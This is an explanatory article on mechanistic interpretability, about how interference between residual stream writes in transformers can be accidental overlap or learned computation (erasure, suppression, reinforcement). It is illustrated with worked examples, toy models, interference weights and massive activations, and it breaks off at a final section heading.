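# Interference between residual stream directions as a learned way of computing in neural networks

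## Background: the residual stream, feature directions and superposition

The components of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, pass information to one another by adding vectors (lists of numbers) to a shared running total called the residual stream. When two of these vectors are not at right angles, they interfere, meaning that each affects what later components read from the other. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, have usually treated this interference as noise that arises because the residual stream has too few dimensions to keep all the vectors at right angles. In some networks, though, interference is part of how the network computes its output. A later component may cancel a vector that an earlier one added, or several weak vectors may reinforce one another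 only for the correct answer.

### How a layer uses the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. It first turns each input token into a vector called an embedding, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The embedding is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position.

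Each layer then makes two additions. The attention block goes first: its heads, which run in parallel, copy information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) follows and works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the MLP's neurons. If $x$ is the stream when it enters the layer, then

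$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \text{Attention}(x) + \text{MLP}(x + \text{Attention}(x)).$$

The MLP takes its input after the attention block has made its addition, so it can respond to that addition within the same layer.

This way of describing transformers goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Components read from it by linear projection and write to it by adding. The vector that a component adds is its *write*. An attention block's write is the sum of its heads' writes, and an MLP's write is the sum of its neurons' writes, each of which is a fixed vector scaled by the neuron's activation. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream until a later component adds the opposite.

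Applying the equation layer after layer gives the final stream as one long sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{layers}} (\text{attention write} + \text{MLP write}),$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding. To get the logits, the model multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix, which holds one output direction per token. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell out, each logit is itself a sum with one term per component.

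Modern transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it and again before the unembedding. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) follow the usual practice of holding the divisor fixed for a given input, which leaves the sum intact and only reweights its terms. However, the divisor depends on the whole stream, so a write that lengthens the stream shrinks every other contribution a little, and a write that cancels an earlier one enlarges whatever remains.

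### Measuring overlap between two writes

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For a first write $a = (3, 4)$ and a second write $b = (-5, 0)$, the dot product is $3 \times (-5) + 4 \times 0 = -15$. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, here 5 and 5, which gives $-15/25 = -0.6$. It depends only on direction and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

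When two writes to the residual stream have a negative cosine, the second removes part of what the first added. If the first write is $a = (3, 4)$ and the second is $b = (-5, 0)$, their cosine is −0.6 and the stream ends up holding $(-2, 4)$. A component that reads along the direction of $a$ gets 5 before the second write and 2 after it. The drop of 3 is the length of $b$ times the size of the cosine. The second write also adds 4 units at right angles to $a$. To remove $a$ completely, the second write would need the same length as $a$ and a cosine of −1 with it, so it would have to be $(-3, -4)$. Writes with a positive cosine reinforce each other. If the second write were $(4, 3)$, whose cosine with $a$ is 0.96, the reading would rise from 5 to 9.8.

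Cosines as large as these often arise by chance in two dimensions but rarely do in a thousand. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.03 when $d$ is 1,000. Writes in a trained model do not point in random directions, so this figure is only a rough guide to what counts as a large overlap.

### Measuring what a component contributes

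*Direct logit attribution* scores a component by taking the dot product of the vector it writes and a token's output direction. Suppose the correct token's output direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is $a$ scaled to length 1. Ignoring normalisation, $a$ then contributes +5 to the logit and $b$ contributes −3, for a total of 2. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) further splits each head's score according to the input position that the head drew on.

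Holding the normalisation divisor fixed reduces accuracy only slightly in at least one worked example. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) applies the method to the gap between two tokens' logits, and the scores add up to within 0.04 of the true gap of 4.31. The same example shows that a small net score can hide large opposing contributions. The final layer's score was only +0.7, but features related to verifying and checking contributed +3.5 at that layer. Other features, including those for "assume" and related verbs, cancelled most of that contribution.

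*Ablation* tests a component by removing its output and observing what changes. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes zero ablation, which sets the component's activations to zero. Another option is to substitute the component's average output over many inputs, which keeps the stream closer to its normal range. In the example above, ablating $b$ would raise the correct token's logit from 2 to 5 if no later component reads $b$.

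Direct logit attribution counts only the direct path from a write to the output, while ablation also captures every effect that runs through later components, including any change in what those components write. A head whose write feeds a later head may therefore have a direct logit attribution close to zero but a large effect when ablated.

### Features as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French or the current word being a person's name. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three candidate definitions and were not strongly attached to the one they chose. In practice, most researchers look for features as directions in activation space, the space of all the vectors that the residual stream (or some other part of the network) can hold. Individual entries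 of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

This practice rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that a network represents a concept as a direction, so that the dot product with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two readings that others had conflated: a weak one, in which some or many features are directions, and a strong one, in which all or nearly all are. On the strong reading, an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its strength. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples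 to the strong form, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, and Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis "a useful approximation that holds in some settings".

*Superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, so the feature directions have to overlap. Many more neurons communicate through the residual stream than it has dimensions. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the 2021 paper calculates that in a 50-layer model, the layers before the midpoint have about 100 times as many, as do the layers after it. But superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. The main evidence is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and Barez and colleagues point out that this can also happen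 in networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A *feature dictionary* is a learned list of directions for rewriting an activation as a sum of a few active features. The usual tool for learning one is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero, and then rebuilds the activation by adding up the dictionary directions, each multiplied by its number. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total size of the numbers.

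A *transcoder* applies the same idea to an MLP's computation. It is a wide, sparsely active network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Transcoders are approximate. When researchers replaced every MLP's output in an 18-layer model with that of a cross-layer transcoder, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

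### The standard picture: overlap as noise

Two feature directions can overlap without the features interfering when they are read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction that are not at right angles. A component can still recover "cat" perfectly if it reads along a different direction, one at right angles to "happy". But when there are more features than dimensions, this can't work for every feature at once, and some readings must pick up traces of other features, whatever directions the components read along.

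Most of the field's intuition about those traces comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. Each value was zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network stored feature $i$ along a vector $W_i$ and recovered it by taking the dot product of the compressed vector with $W_i$, adding a learned bias $b_i$ and applying a ReLU.

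Without the ReLU, the training loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum falls as the network stores more features at full length. The second is interference. It squares each dot product, so overlap of either sign raises the loss, and a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

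With the ReLU, when only feature $i$ is on, at full strength, its interference with feature $j$ adds $I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$ to the loss. If the dot product is negative and the bias is zero, this term is zero. The simplest arrangement that uses this stores two features in one dimension, as +1 and −1. When only the first feature is on, the network computes 1 for it and −1 for the second, which the ReLU clips to 0, so both outputs are correct. When both features are fully on, they cancel and both outputs are incorrectly 0.

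Whether that failure matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, a given pair is on together in about one of every 10,000 inputs. The trained networks stored more features as the features became sparser. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so each feature produces a small false positive reading on its neighbours. A negative bias can push those readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them, but it also lowers the true reading unless the network lengthens its vectors to compensate.

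Feature directions are far easier to pack into larger spaces, because the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The standard picture therefore treats interference as an unwanted side effect that geometry keeps small and nonlinear functions filter out. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger networks in which no features interfere, but warned that it was "very unclear" what would carry over from their toy models.

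Conclusions about overlap from the toy task may not carry over to language models. In the toy task, features occur independently and the network only has to reproduce each one, so any trace of one feature in the reading of another is an error by definition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that the result changes when features tend to occur together. A language model also has a different task, which is to predict the next token. Many writes to the residual stream contribute to the same logits, so a write that points against an earlier one could be correcting it. Elhage and colleagues (2021) saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space in the stream by reading information and writing out its negative. This raises the question of whether overlap between writes can be useful, and whether training produces it for that reason.

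## What separates deliberate interference from accidental overlap

Overlap between two writes is *deliberate interference* when training selected it because it lowers the loss, a measure of prediction error. It is *accidental interference* when the directions overlap only because there is too little room to keep them separate, and the overlap either doesn't help with the task or harms it. "Deliberate" doesn't imply intention here, only that training adjusts the weights to lower the loss and an overlap that lowers it tends to survive.

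Interference is deliberate only if removing it, with everything else left in place, would make the network worse. This test applies to the overlap itself, because superposition as a whole can lower the loss even when the overlap raises it. For example, a toy network that packs five independent features into two dimensions has a lower loss than one that stores two and drops three, so training favors the packing. But the loss would be lower still if the five directions didn't overlap, so their overlap is accidental.

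*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction, but bases it on how the features are related rather than on what the overlap does to the loss. Interference is "incidental" when a network reuses dimensions for features that rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, and "structural" when features share dimensions because they are related, as the days of the week are. An attention head that usefully cancels another head's write can therefore be deliberate interference without any meaningful geometry.

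Deliberate interference takes three forms:

- *Erasure* is the removal of an earlier write by a later component that adds its negative. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, break it into three steps: a component writes a vector, other components read it and use it, and an erasing component then reads it and writes the negative.
- *Suppression* is a component pushing down an output that other components are pushing up. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a possible case in a model that places digits in a grid. When a digit already appears in a column, one attention head lowers that digit's logit for every cell of the column and slightly raises it in neighbouring columns.
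- *Reinforcement* is overlapping writes adding up on the right answer. It can arise among features that tend to occur together, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports.

Erasure and suppression both involve opposing vectors. Suppression works by changing the output, while erasure clears a direction from the stream and may hardly change the output if every component that uses the direction has already read it.

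### A worked example

For example, the feature directions $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.3, 0.954)$ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3. If a component detects the first feature and writes $2u$, a later component that reads along $v$ gets $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, even though the second feature is absent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits any such reading into a signal from the feature itself, cross-talk from other features, and a residual that no feature accounts for; in this example, the whole 0.6 is cross-talk.

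Now suppose another component adds $-0.6v$, which is $(-0.18, -0.572)$. The stream then holds $(1.82, -0.572)$. The reading along $v$ falls to 0, and the reading along $u$ falls from 2 to 1.82. Because the directions overlap, removing the false reading also removes 9% of the true one.

The size of this correction must depend on how strongly the first feature is present. If the second feature is also present, with strength 1, the stream holds $2u + v$ and the reading along $v$ is 1.6. Subtracting $0.6v$ leaves the correct value of 1, whereas subtracting the entire reading along $v$ would erase the second feature.

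Training has produced corrections of this kind in at least one small network. Shi and colleagues describe a model that learned to output the absolute values of its inputs, using fewer neurons than it would need to handle each input separately. Some of its neurons serve two inputs with unequal weights. Suppose a neuron reads the first input with weight 2 and the second with weight −½, and writes to the two outputs with weights ½ and 2. When the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the neuron's activation is 2, so it correctly writes 1 to the first output but writes 4 instead of 0 to the second. For these inputs, another neuron pushes the second output below zero, and a final ReLU sets it to 0.

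Small errors matter more when later layers build on the features. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) say that a network represents a set of on/off features with interference $\varepsilon$ if each feature can be read, on every input, to within $\varepsilon$ of its true value of 0 or 1. A looser standard requires only that the reading be higher when the feature is on than when it is off, so the gap can be arbitrarily small. They prove that for some pairs of features that meet only the looser standard, no MLP layer can make "both are on" readable even by that standard. With a small enough $\varepsilon$, a layer can combine features reliably, but its output contains new errors. Their design for deep networks therefore alternates computing layers with layers that shrink the interference. The proof gives a reason training might favour such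 corrections, but it doesn't show that trained language models contain them.

### Four tests

The arithmetic of the example can't show whether the interference is deliberate. A component might write $-0.6v$ for an unrelated reason and cancel the false reading by luck. Four tests help to tell the cases apart:

1. The *training test*: the pattern is absent at initialisation, when the weights are still random, and appears during training.
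2. The *dependence test*: the later write changes when an experimenter alters the earlier one.
3. The *loss test*: removing the interaction raises the loss.
4. The *chance test*: the writes oppose or reinforce each other more than independent writes would.

The training test rules out patterns that come from the architecture or from random weights. Random weights can produce such patterns. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide MLP with random weights lets you read out whether both inputs in any pair are on, as long as few inputs are on at once. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to opposing writes by neighbouring layers of OLMo 7B, a language model with public checkpoints. It found no consistent opposition 5% of the way through training. By 21%, opposition had begun to appear in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and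 spread.

Training can preserve overlap that isn't useful. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own, so the task did not require features to share neurons. Random initialisation still sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and training then preserved the sharing, helped by noise or by a penalty that encourages sparse activations.

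The dependence test shows whether one write is a response to another. Janiak and colleagues ran it on a four-layer model by blocking the path through which certain later heads read an early head's output. In a normal run, a median of 12% of that output remained in the stream after those heads had written, compared with 91% when the path was blocked. But a response may be useless or harmful. Also, in a model with normalisation, altering any write changes the divisor, which shifts every later write a little.

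The dependence test also misses interference between components that cannot read each other's output. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer model whose two attention heads attend to different tokens and whose writes form interference patterns. The model solves its task perfectly. Because the heads run in parallel, altering one head's write cannot change the other's, even though training shaped the two together.

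The loss test comes closest to the definition, but it is hard to remove only the interaction, because ablating a component also removes everything else it does. Even a clean removal can mislead when two large writes cancel completely. Deleting either one may badly damage the output, so the test would make each write look important, although deleting both would change nothing.

Researchers can also misidentify the cause of a lower loss. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about a network with 50 neurons that Braun and colleagues trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It had a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the overlapping directions of the fixed random embedding had added an unintended linear term to the target. When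 they set that term to zero, the advantage disappeared.

For the chance test, Patrawala and colleagues used two baselines for how much independent writes would overlap. The first uses random vectors, for which a cosine below −0.1 in 4,096 dimensions lies about six standard deviations from the mean. Layers have preferred directions, however, so the second draws each layer's write independently from the writes that layer produces. Against this baseline, a typical case of opposition between neighbouring layers is only about three standard deviations from the mean.

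Feature directions need a baseline of their own, because packing forces them to overlap. If $n$ directions share $d$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two has a cosine of magnitude at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}},$$

a result known as the Welch bound. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is 0.03. This is the least overlap that packing forces, and chance can produce much more. If the 10,000 directions were random, about a third of the pairs would exceed 0.03, and the largest of the roughly 50 million cosines would be about 0.18. When researchers search all the pairs for large overlaps, only one well above 0.18 suggests that something relates the two directions, and even that does not show what. For writes the test is weaker still, since a later layer reads a stream that already contains the earlier write, and there was never much reason to expect the two to be independent.

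A pattern that passes the training, dependence and chance tests is a learned response, but it could still have no effect on the loss or increase it. Calling it deliberate also requires evidence that it lowers the loss.

### Interference weights in a toy model

The loss test is easiest to apply to a single connection. A *virtual weight* is the strength of the direct connection between two units that communicate through the residual stream, such as a feature and a logit. In the simplest case, it is the dot product of the direction the first unit writes and the direction the second reads. If those directions overlap because the residual stream has too few dimensions to keep them orthogonal, the virtual weight is nonzero even when the connection is not useful to the network. Researchers call such a weight an *interference weight*.

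Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note on preliminary results, considered two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between a weight and its value in an ideal network that has room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is an interference weight if removing it does not increase the loss.

Two copies of a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions were trained from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Repeating a training run is therefore a helpful addition to the training test. But when a network had a more complicated set of connections to learn, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small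 weights would no longer have separated them.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that removing weights one at a time ignores their joint effects. It ranks the toy model's weights, keeps the highest-ranked ones and removes the rest together. With the best ranking, the filtered model had a lower loss than the original, so the interference weights were harmful as a group.

### Interference weights in a trained transformer

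Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, extended this work to a transformer trained on text and code. It has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Fixed sine and cosine waves encode each token's position. The model has no biases or normalisation, and without normalisation, every direct path between two units is a fixed product of matrices. To get more interpretable units than neurons, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's error back separately to keep the output the same.

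The virtual weights fall into six families. Three lead to the logits: one from the current token and its position, one from the transcoder features, and one from the tokens and positions that attention heads draw on. Two lead to the features, one from the current input and one from what the heads copy. The last family determines where the heads attend. Together they contain 331 million virtual weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model, because each pair of units has its own weight.

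Turner and colleagues scored these weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training text. This is an approximation, based on a quantity called the Fisher information, to the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Its unit is the nat, which is also the unit of the loss. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is 0.25 when the model gives the token a 50% chance and about 0.001 when it gives it 0.1%, so even a large weight has little effect on an implausible token.

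*Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, which makes it the loss test for a single connection. A negative score means that the weight is harmful. For the same kind of weight, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s w \cdot \mathbf{1}_{j\ \text{is correct}}\right],$$

where the last factor is 1 if $j$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise.

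The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the second term of the formula is always zero. Since the weight is positive, the first term is negative whenever "IN" is the current token, and removing the weight would lower the loss every time. By the same formula, a *negative* weight towards a token that never comes next is always helpful, which is the simplest way for suppression to reduce the loss.

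The weight from "IN" to "utions" is the clearest measured case of accidental interference in a trained transformer. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths push the probability of "utions" down. Ranking by effectiveness removes it from the top of the list and puts "E" second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. If training had set each virtual weight separately, nothing would have made this one large.

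Most weights are harder to classify. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, about 40% were harmful on average, and 12.7% had no effect. Chance would produce roughly the same split between helpful and harmful, so a small positive score is weak evidence that training selected a connection. The size of the effects is better evidence. The helpful scores in the sample add up to about 13 times the harmful ones, and within each family the strongest helpful weight has at least about ten times the effect of any harmful one.

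Many of the weights can be removed with little effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss on held-out text by about 0.01 nats, from a baseline of 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the 30% left after the smaller cut was about 99 million weights, more than 30 times the original model's parameter count. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, which roughly matches that parameter count, performance was much worse. Ranking the weights by helpfulness might work better, since they estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, though reaching 99% would take 13.6% of the weights. They suspect that the model needs so many connections because its units are single tokens, and that it would need fewer if the units were, say, languages or parts of speech.

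### A hard case: the newline feature

One transcoder feature in this model responds strongly only to newline characters, mostly in repeated declarations in code, and weakly to some other whitespace. Its largest positive inputs come from position in the text, as a position detector's would, but position reaches the feature both directly and through the attention heads, and the two inputs nearly cancel. When Turner and colleagues plotted one against the other across 271 stretches of text, the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.993 and accounted for about 91% of the variation ($r^2$ = 0.912). The sum of the two inputs is roughly constant and, at its largest, supplies only about 30% of the input needed for the feature to fire.

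The feature's strongest negative weights come from whitespace tokens. The attention heads pick up code such as "public" and ");" and push the feature up by similar amounts at newlines and at other whitespace. The negative weights mean that other whitespace needs a much larger push before the feature fires. They are among the feature's most helpful inputs, so they pass the loss test. They suppress a feature inside the network, and here the opposing write comes first because the token's embedding is in the stream before the attention heads add anything.

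It is harder to say whether the cancellation between the two position inputs is deliberate. Any two varying quantities with a constant sum have a slope of exactly −1 when plotted against each other, so a slope near −1 mostly shows that position has little overall effect on the feature, as one would expect of a feature that detects newlines. Turner and colleagues also trained the transcoder on the finished model, and it reads the stream after the attention heads have written to it. The transcoder's training may therefore have picked out a direction along which the position inputs already cancelled.

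The dependence test does not help because both inputs come from the same position embedding, so altering it would change both. Removing only one input would probably raise the loss, since the other would then distort the feature's response, but that would show only that each input has to offset the other. A more informative experiment would replace both inputs with the average of their sum. If the loss stayed the same, the two inputs would only be cancelling each other for this feature.

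The most plausible explanation is that the model uses position information for other purposes, some of it leaks into this feature's direction, and the attention input offsets the leak. The attention input would then act like $-0.6v$ in the two-vector example, as a useful correction needed only because of accidental overlap. The measurements show that the inputs cancel, but not that training selected the cancellation.

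## Writing a vector and erasing it later

In erasure, the two writes come from components in different layers, which makes cancellation easier to test. Elhage and colleagues (2021) conjectured that some components erase earlier writes to free up limited space in the residual stream. They based this on two patterns in models' weights. Some neurons write nearly the opposite of the direction they read, and some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and write back the negative of part of what they read there. They also warned that these components might delete information only in certain cases, which would make the deletion part of a specific computation rather than a general way to free up space.

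The conjecture makes sense because many components read from the same stream. Suppose layer 0 writes a vector of length 5 that only layer 1 uses. If the vector stays in the stream, any later component whose reading direction has a cosine of 0.1 with it picks up 0.5 units of irrelevant signal. When there are 100 times as many neurons as dimensions, many reading directions will overlap with the vector at least this much. A single component that removes the vector solves the problem for all of them, so training doesn't have to adjust each one separately. It also lets other components reuse the direction, but the erasing component has less capacity for other work.

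### Erasure in a four-layer model

Janiak and colleagues looked for erasure in GELU-4L, a small language model that Neel Nanda trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. It has four layers, with eight attention heads in each, and a 512-dimensional residual stream. To follow a write through the layers, they defined the *projection ratio* of a vector $a$ onto a write $b$:

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

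The ratio $a \cdot b / \|b\|^2$ is the fraction of $b$ that $a$ contains. If a head writes $b = (3, 4)$ and the stream later holds $(-2, 4)$, the ratio is $(-6 + 16)/25 = 0.4$, so 40% of the write is left. A later component that added $(-5, 0)$ has a ratio of $-15/25 = -0.6$, so it removed 60% of the write. Unlike cosine similarity, the ratio depends on length. The vector $(-10, 0)$ points the same way as $(-5, 0)$ but has a ratio of $-1.2$, so adding it removes more than the head wrote.

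Janiak and colleagues computed these ratios on 300 samples of the training data. The clearest case was L0H2 (layer 0, head 2, both counted from zero). The fraction of its output in the stream rose to about 1 when the head wrote, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention block in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output. Their combined ratio had a median of −0.907, so they typically removed about 91% of that output. In at least a quarter of cases the ratio was −1.13 or lower, which means that the heads removed more than L0H2 had written.

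The dependence test in the previous section showed that the six heads were responding to L0H2. An attention head computes which positions to attend to and, separately, the values it copies from them. Janiak and colleagues blocked the path from L0H2 to the six heads by subtracting L0H2's output from the stream only where those heads compute their values. With the path blocked, 0.91 of L0H2's output remained instead of 0.12. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this path. The remaining fraction of L0H2's output still fell later in the network, which suggests that other components also help erase it.

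These experiments show that L0H2 writes to the residual stream and that layer 2 later removes its output. Janiak and colleagues did not identify any component that uses the output before it is removed, so its purpose is unknown.

### Why direct logit attribution fails

Direct logit attribution treats every write as if it reached the end of the network intact. Suppose an early head adds 2 to a token's logit, and this causes later heads to subtract 1.8. The method credits the early head with 2, although its net effect is 0.2.

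To see how much this matters for L0H2, Janiak and colleagues took the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 training samples and measured how much each head contributed to the difference between their logits. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on L0H2. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.70, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.61, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

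They then found four tokens whose output directions line up with L0H2's output: "bottom", "State", "Church" and a double underscore, which is common in Python code. To expose the error, they wrote a prompt for each token that makes it the natural continuation. One prompt describes something in a cupboard and ends "either on the top or on the". The model's logit for "bottom" was 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and direct logit attribution gave L0H2 a substantial score. But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score hardly changed. The same replacement severely disrupted the scores of other heads that ranked highly on these prompts.

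L0H2 favours "bottom" whatever the text is about, so it isn't computing the answer from the prompt. But a head that always favours "bottom" could still raise that logit, so this experiment alone doesn't show that L0H2's contribution is cancelled. The evidence for cancellation is the negative correlation with the erasing heads.

Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, which exposes constant preferences, and comparing the scores with intervention results. Those results also need careful interpretation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later component that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Direct logit attribution scores the first component at $x$, but ablating it lowers the logit by only $0.3x$, because the later subtraction also disappears. They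 count this as erasure only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If a third component causes both effects, they may cancel without either component erasing the other.

Similar responses occur in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. Some late MLPs normally lowered the logit of the model's top prediction, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was ablated. Rushing and Nanda traced part of this effect to small sets of neurons, which varied from prompt to prompt, in models including Llama-7B. They also found that perhaps 30% of the apparent compensation comes from the final normalisation rather than any component's response. Both studies measured effects on logits, so we cannot tell from them whether the late components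 were clearing a direction from the stream or suppressing an output.

### Massive activations

A few enormous entries in the residual stream are a more direct case of erasure in large models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as an entry whose magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. They occur in only two of the 4,096 dimensions, and only on the first token and the first full stop or newline. They appear in layer 2 of 32, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink.

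Massive activations line up with individual entries of the residual stream, which is surprising because the architecture gives those entries no special status. A likely reason is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately. Which entries the activations line up with seems to be arbitrary. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random seed. No entry was among the three largest in more than one run.

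The massive values shrink at the end because late blocks cancel them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) measured the output of every attention block and MLP in several models. One or two early MLPs write the massive values, and one or a few late blocks write values of similar size and opposite sign. The blocks in between typically contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to those entries. The table shows where this happens in six of the models, counting layers from 1.

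| Model | Layers | Blocks that write the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | MLP 2 | MLP 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | MLP 4 | MLP 39, attention 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLPs 4 and 5 | MLP 27, attention 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | MLP 5 | MLPs 45, 46 and 47, attention 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP 7 | MLPs 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | MLP 7 | Attention 40 |

Other studies report broadly similar results. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports unusually large output weights in the MLPs of layer 2 and the last two layers of LLaMA2-7B, and describes the cancellation as gradual. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to a single layer in each model, where the normalisation weights and the MLP jointly produce them.

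The MLPs in these models can produce such large values because they multiply two projections of their input together. Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that, for an entry $k$ that becomes massive, the MLP's output is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a particular direction and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number. All the massive entries share nearly the same $s$, so an input that lines up with it triggers them together and in nearly fixed proportions. The first token lines up with $s$ in almost every prompt. It can attend only to itself, so each early attention block applies the same linear map to it whatever text follows. In all seven models that they tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

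The cancelling block reads the stream after normalisation, which limits every entry to at most the square root of the number of dimensions, or 64 in LLaMA2-7B. If a massive value dominates the stream, the normalised vector is almost the same whether the value was 2,000 or 3,000, so the block can't simply copy the value and reverse its sign. It has to write a nearly fixed amount that it learned in training. This can work because the value varies little. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

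### What the massive activations are for

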